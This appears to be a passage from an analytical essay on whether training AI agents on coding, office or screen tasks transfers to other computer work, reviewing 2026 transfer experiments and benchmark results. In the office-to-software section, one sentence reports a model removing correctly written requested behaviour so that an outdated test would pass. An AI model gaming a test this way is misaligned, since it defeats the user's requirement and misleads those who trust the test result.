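His point about long attempts has held up best. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and processing images adds to the cost. Suppose a model completes half of its 30-step tasks but only 5% of its 300-step tasks, and trains on groups of eight attempts, which are useful only if they include both a success and a failure. The expected number of steps per useful group is

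$$\frac{8n}{1-p^8-(1-p)^8},$$

where $n$ is the number of steps and $p$ the chance of success. That comes to about 240 steps for the short tasks and 7,100 for the long ones, or 30 times as many. Rewards for partial progress would reduce the difference. The low strict scores on OSWorld 2.0 are what one would expect from this problem, but long coding tasks suffer from it too, so it explains slow progress on long work better than it explains why coding came first.

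Patel was also right that data was scarce, and the scarcity was a serious obstacle. He quoted the company Mechanize, which compared the problem to trying to train GPT-4 on only the text that existed in 1980. But he allowed that models might already have learned a good deal about how interfaces work from training on text, and this seems to have been closer to the truth. OpenCUA overcame much of the obstacle on short tasks with tens of thousands of recordings, far less data than Mechanize's comparison suggests was needed.

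Patel's prediction about methods was the least accurate, at least for short tasks. By his count, developers had needed two years after GPT-4's launch to release o1, a model trained to reason about problems with checkable answers, and he expected computer use to be a much messier problem. Yet ComputerRL demonstrated large-scale reinforcement learning on desktop tasks two months after his essay, and scores on short tasks rose quickly afterwards. Patel also doubted that developers would soon get models to build their own practice interfaces, but by May 2026 coding agents had built such interfaces for CUA-GYM.

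He was still probably right to bet against the tax forecast. In November 2026, even the best agents failed more than half of OSWorld 2.0's workflows under strict scoring. One of those workflows is filing an expense claim, and a year's taxes involve many more receipts and decisions. Most people wouldn't trust a tax return to an agent that fails so often on smaller jobs. Patel's own forecast gave even odds that by 2028 AI would handle a small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, so it can't be judged yet.

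His main doubt about AI in general, separate from computer use, was that models didn't learn his preferences over time as an employee would. For this reason, he rated them five out of ten on simple language jobs such as tidying transcripts. Coding agents had a similar weakness. When Claude Code condensed its history into a summary, it often undid an earlier improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. A programmer can record that reason in a comment or protect the improvement with a test, but much of what an office assistant needs to remember about an employer is never written down.

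## Whether skill at coding carries over to other computer work

Training on one kind of computer work often improves a model's performance on others. In one 2026 experiment, practice on office tasks raised a model's score on a software benchmark by 5.8 percentage points, although none of the practice tasks involved software engineering. The model seems to carry over mainly general work habits, such as checking results before finishing. The evidence that coding skill helps a model operate graphical interfaces is weaker, because most experiments that include both kinds of work train on them together.

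### What would count as transfer

If agents have one general ability to act, practice in any domain should help in every other, whereas separate abilities would keep the gains where the practice was. The difference can be expressed as a ratio for two domains, A and B:

$$T = \frac{\text{gain on B from practice on A}}{\text{gain on B from equal practice on B}}$$

A value of $T$ near 1 would suggest that A and B depend on a single ability, and a value near 0 would suggest that they depend on separate ones. A negative value means that practice on A makes the model worse at B. Most experiments measure only the numerator, so they can show that some skill transferred but not whether it was a large share of what direct practice on B would have taught.

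The word "domain" causes a further difficulty, because it can refer to a subject, an interface or a kind of feedback.

| Job | Subject | Interface | Feedback during the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug from the terminal | Software | Text | Test results |
| Fixing the same bug in an editor with the mouse | Software | Screen | Test results |
| Filling blank cells with a script | Office work | Text | A count of remaining blanks |
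| Choosing a restaurant from saved files and emails | Everyday planning | Text | Little |
| Filing an expense claim on a web portal | Office work | Screen | Little |

The top and bottom rows differ in all three respects, so a gap between coding agents and computer-use agents isn't enough to identify which difference matters. A transfer experiment provides evidence only about the differences it includes.

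### From office work to software

In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web research and similar work. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 turns of tool calls, and a program graded the final files against several criteria. The researchers first trained the model to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another open model, Kimi K2.6. They then used reinforcement learning on the same tasks, giving partial credit for each criterion met.

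| Benchmark | Kind of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | Same as in training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | Long jobs across many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling functions correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line tasks | 44.9% | 47.7% |

Mehta and colleagues trained the model only once and don't claim statistical significance. A rough check is possible for SWE-Bench Pro because a companion paper, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), reports 77 problems that the model solved only after training. The net gain was about 42 of 731 problems, so the trained model must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. If training had made no difference, a split as uneven as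 77 to 35 would occur well under once in a thousand times. A second training run could still give a different result. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 is much less certain, because it amounts to only two or three tasks if that version has 89 tasks, as version 2.1 does.

On software tasks, the trained model also ran a formal test in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, and its patches added an average of 112 lines instead of 416. Ritchie and colleagues compared attempts at the same tasks before and after training, and describe similar mistakes in both kinds of work. In a course-planning task, the original model noted that every course had to be at second-year level, then broke the rule while fixing an overloaded semester. In a software task, it wrote the requested behaviour correctly, then removed it to pass an outdated test. The trained model kept to the requirement both times. These examples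 come from tasks the model solved only after training, so they don't show how common each change was.

Several things other than practice on office tasks could have contributed. The tasks included terminal and browser use, which overlap with a coding agent's work. Kimi K2.6 may have passed on habits from its own coding training, and Mehta and colleagues didn't test the imitation stage separately. They also gave low-scoring attempts some reward for using tools and finishing normally, which could have taught the model simply to keep trying. The researchers work for Surge AI, the data company that built the tasks, so they had an interest in showing that its data is widely useful.

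The main change between training and testing was the subject. The office tasks and the software benchmarks both used text tools, and programs graded both. The result is good evidence that skill can carry over from one subject to another, but it provides little evidence about whether skill carries over to work done through a screen. The experiment also had no comparison model with equal practice on software, so $T$ is unknown.

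### From coding to other coding

In a later experiment from the same company, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming and terminal tasks. The reward was the share of requested checks that passed, or zero if a change broke anything that had worked before. The model improved on all six coding and terminal benchmarks tested. Its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which tests adding new features to existing projects, and from 1 to 5 of 20 tasks on SWE-Marathon, where experts might need up to 400 hours to build one system.

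Most of the original model's failures on DeepSWE were near misses, with the median failed attempt passing 86% of the target tests. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and learned "a way of finishing work". That habit ought to help on OSWorld 2.0 too, where agents often complete only part of a workflow. This is a guess, because the experiment included no desktop or office benchmark.

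Coding practice raised one model's SWE-Bench Pro score by 4.7 points, while office practice raised a different model's score by 5.8 points. The larger gain doesn't show that office tasks teach programming better, because the two models differed and had very different starting scores, one at 60.1% and the other at 20.5%.

Skills can also transfer poorly within programming. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) found that training on short, self-contained programs did not transfer effectively to fixing issues in a whole repository. Training a model to write documentation for repositories worked better, even though documentation seems further from bug fixing. When file-editing actions were removed from another set of training examples, the model fixed far fewer issues. These tests, which used 50 relatively easy problems, suggest that practice in exploring a large project and changing its files matters more for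 transfer than whether the practice task counts as "coding".

### From code to the screen

The cleanest test would be to train one copy of a model only on code and another only on using screens, then compare them on desktop tasks where neither can run code. The experiments below approximate this test in different ways.

Microsoft's *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) describes a small model trained in five stages: finding things on a screen, imitating mouse-and-keyboard demonstrations, coding and terminal work, imitating demonstrations that mixed clicks with code, and reinforcement learning. It scored 45.56% on OSWorld-Verified after the mouse-and-keyboard demonstrations, 55.84% after the mixed ones and 66.0% at the end. The coding stage may have contributed to the first ten-point gain, but so may the mixed demonstrations. The coding stage also included desktop tasks solved with scripts, so the model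 was learning office work at the same time.

*OS-Helix* (2026) better isolates the effect of the demonstrations. Two copies of a model each learned from 10,000 examples, one from screen-only examples and the other from a mixture of screen and code, and both could use code in the test. The screen-only copy scored 57.56% and the mixed copy 60.61%, while the same model without this training scored 46.50%. Screen-only training therefore added about 11 points and mixed training about 14, which makes $T$ about 0.8. This is an unusually direct measurement, but it measures transfer from screens to mixed work instead of from code to screens, and both sets of examples taught desktop tasks.

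In the same paper, removing every example from the nine kinds of application that OSWorld tests cut the desktop training set from about 31,000 examples to 17,000, but lowered the score only from 62.75% to 62.31%. This is strong evidence of a general skill at operating programs, although the underlying model may have encountered the tested applications earlier. By contrast, EvoCUA-8B did far worse on *OpenComputer*'s wider range of programs than on OSWorld-Verified. How well desktop skill carries over to other programs therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and its training.

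Training that includes code can make models better at tasks done only through the screen. *OS-Wizard* (2026) trained models on 10,900 demonstrations that combined clicks with code in specialised software, and the models also got better at general desktop tasks using only the screen. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), Alibaba researchers trained two models on attempts to rebuild a running application, which required operating the original, writing a copy and comparing the two. Both models improved on three coding benchmarks and two computer-use benchmarks, by as much as 17.9 points over the first checkpoint measured during training. Neither project separates the effect of code from that of clicks.

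*Breaking the Data Barrier* (2025) compared 11 kinds of training data that did not involve graphical interfaces and found that mathematics problems, even in text alone, improved agents that worked with screens. This suggests that screen skills are not wholly separate from other skills. Text can't teach a model where a button is, so the mathematics presumably helped it reason about what to do next. That fits the evidence that early computer-use agents had trouble with procedures as well as clicking.

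Another approach is to keep the model fixed and change the software it operates. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) entered one agent in four competitions on physical-world tasks, building software for each that the agent could control with a mouse and keyboard. The paper claims only "sparks of evidence" that computer skills generalise this way. Because people had to design a program for every competition, even a good result would not show how much of the ability came from the model and how much from the software.

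### Where transfer failed

Training a model on one subject can also make it worse at others. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) tracked a model during reinforcement learning on mathematics. After 100 training steps, its accuracy had risen 1.74 points on mathematics and fallen 0.31 points on other subjects, and the gap widened as training continued. Mathematics did help screen agents in *Breaking the Data Barrier*, but those agents were then trained on screens, whereas *Breaking Barriers* tested other subjects without any further training in them. Training on mathematics may make a new skill easier to learn without teaching the skill itself.

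*Gym-V* (2026) trained models on one game and tested them on others. Most of the improvement was limited to the game they trained on, and some scores fell. The paper attributes this to models learning a "default strategy" that works in one setting but is wrong in another. Similarly, a coding agent working on a desktop could edit a file directly, as it would in a coding task, while another program has it open.

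Broader comparisons are less discouraging. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment at a time and found that most of them improved in environments they hadn't seen, though the gains varied widely between environments and performance sometimes fell. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that training transfers better when the environment gives the agent a lot of information about the environment's state and requires more planning. The researchers tested the effect of information directly by adding irrelevant details to what the agent observed, which improved performance in other domains. Their evidence about planning is only correlational.

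Those findings may explain why long office tasks helped with software while short programs didn't. Both office files and repositories are full of material the agent has to sort through. What the model saw in earlier training probably matters too. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reports strong transfer in mathematics, code and science, which are common in the text models learn from, and very little in abstract logic, which is rarer. If so, practice may partly work by making a model use knowledge it already has. Skills would then transfer more easily to a well-documented program than to a company's private software.

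### Which route agents choose

Agents on OSWorld 2.0 could often finish a task through either code or the screen. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, programming interfaces and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 devoted about 37% to programming and 37% to the graphical interface. The agents were officially given only screen controls, so they presumably typed many of their commands into a terminal window. Across the agents examined, terminal commands made up 24.7% of actions, compared with 27.4% for clicks.

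Neither style was clearly better. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks and Opus 4.7 on 31%, but Opus 4.7 fully completed more tasks in the benchmark's main results. Writing code may have earned partial credit quickly, while using the screen may have revealed details needed for a complete solution. MiniMax M3, which switched unproductively between the two more than the others did, scored zero on 45% of tasks. It was also a weaker model, which may explain both the switching and the zeros. *OSWORLD 2.0* calls these "descriptive patterns rather than causal comparisons" because it has one run per model and can't separate a model's style from its ability.

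Models seem to have to learn when to work through the screen and when to use code. *Mage-VL-Cowork* found that even leading models clicked through repetitive edits that a script could have handled, and changed files on disk while an open application held an older version in memory. Redesigning the harness, partly by removing tools, improved the demonstrations used for training. A small model trained on demonstrations from an agent with screen and code tools scored 12.5 points higher than one trained on demonstrations from an agent that could also read the accessibility tree.

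Programming skill can make screen work faster and cheaper, as well as replace it. In *RecreationWorld*, Claude Opus 4.8 rebuilt 50 Windows applications in two ways. It either requested each screen action separately or wrote short programs that carried out several actions and returned only the observations it specified. Quality was similar, but the programs cut the average time from 4.12 hours to 3.04 and the estimated cost from $90.50 to $41.58. The model attempted each task once per condition.

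### Coding agents sold for office work

Developers increasingly treat coding agents and general computer-use agents as the same product. Anthropic offers Claude Cowork for general computer work, OpenAI added ChatGPT Work to the same app as Codex, and OpenClaw handles personal tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes Cowork, Codex and OpenClaw as systems that browse the web, manage files, run code and operate desktop programs.

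Many people who don't write software have taken up coding agents, including more than a million weekly users of Codex, according to OpenAI's June 2026 figures.

This is evidence that a coding agent is a useful base for a general assistant. It is much weaker evidence that coding skill transfers to other computer work, because an analyst who isn't a developer may still use Codex to write a script. The user and perhaps the subject are different, but the interface is the same. A weekly count also doesn't measure how often the work succeeded. GPT-6 Astra failed more than a third of its attempts at ShellBench's assistant-style tasks.

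### One ability or several

The first evidence for a single ability is that models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that one common factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Separate abilities that developed independently would be expected to produce several factors. The office experiment adds causal evidence, because practice in one subject improved performance in another. Ma and colleagues' harness also helped on both the command line and the desktop. On this account, agents learn general habits, such as keeping track of requirements, but a bad interface or an unfamiliar program can stop them from using those habits.

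The factor analysis is less decisive than it looks, because a company with more computing power and data can improve its models at everything at once. Scores would then rise together even if every ability needed its own training, so correlation across models can't show whether training a model on coding improves its other computer work.

The strongest evidence for separate abilities comes from cases where general improvement should have helped but didn't. Claude Opus 5.5 did far better on OS-Omni's Linux tasks than on its iOS tasks, and between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 OpenAI's desktop score rose much more than its coding score. Those who believe in a single ability can attribute both results to the interface, but if agents need practice on every new platform before they can use that ability, the theory no longer predicts when they will work in a new field. Those who believe in separate abilities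 have to explain why practice on office tasks improved software repair at all. Most plausibly, planning and checking transfer widely while knowledge of particular programs transfers much less, so an agent needs both.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) rates performance and breadth separately, which suits this position better than a fixed sequence of stages. A system is "competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult and "expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile, and it can hold either rank on a narrow set of tasks or a general one. The scheme also treats autonomy separately, since people may choose to give a capable system little independence. A coding agent could then be expert but narrow, while a computer-use agent is broader but less skilled, and either could be developed first.

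An agent's breadth rating still depends on whether domains are defined by subject or by interface. An agent that can do any accounting job with scripts but can't operate accounting software through its graphical interface is broad by the first definition and narrow by the second. It would be of little use to an employer whose software has no programming interface.
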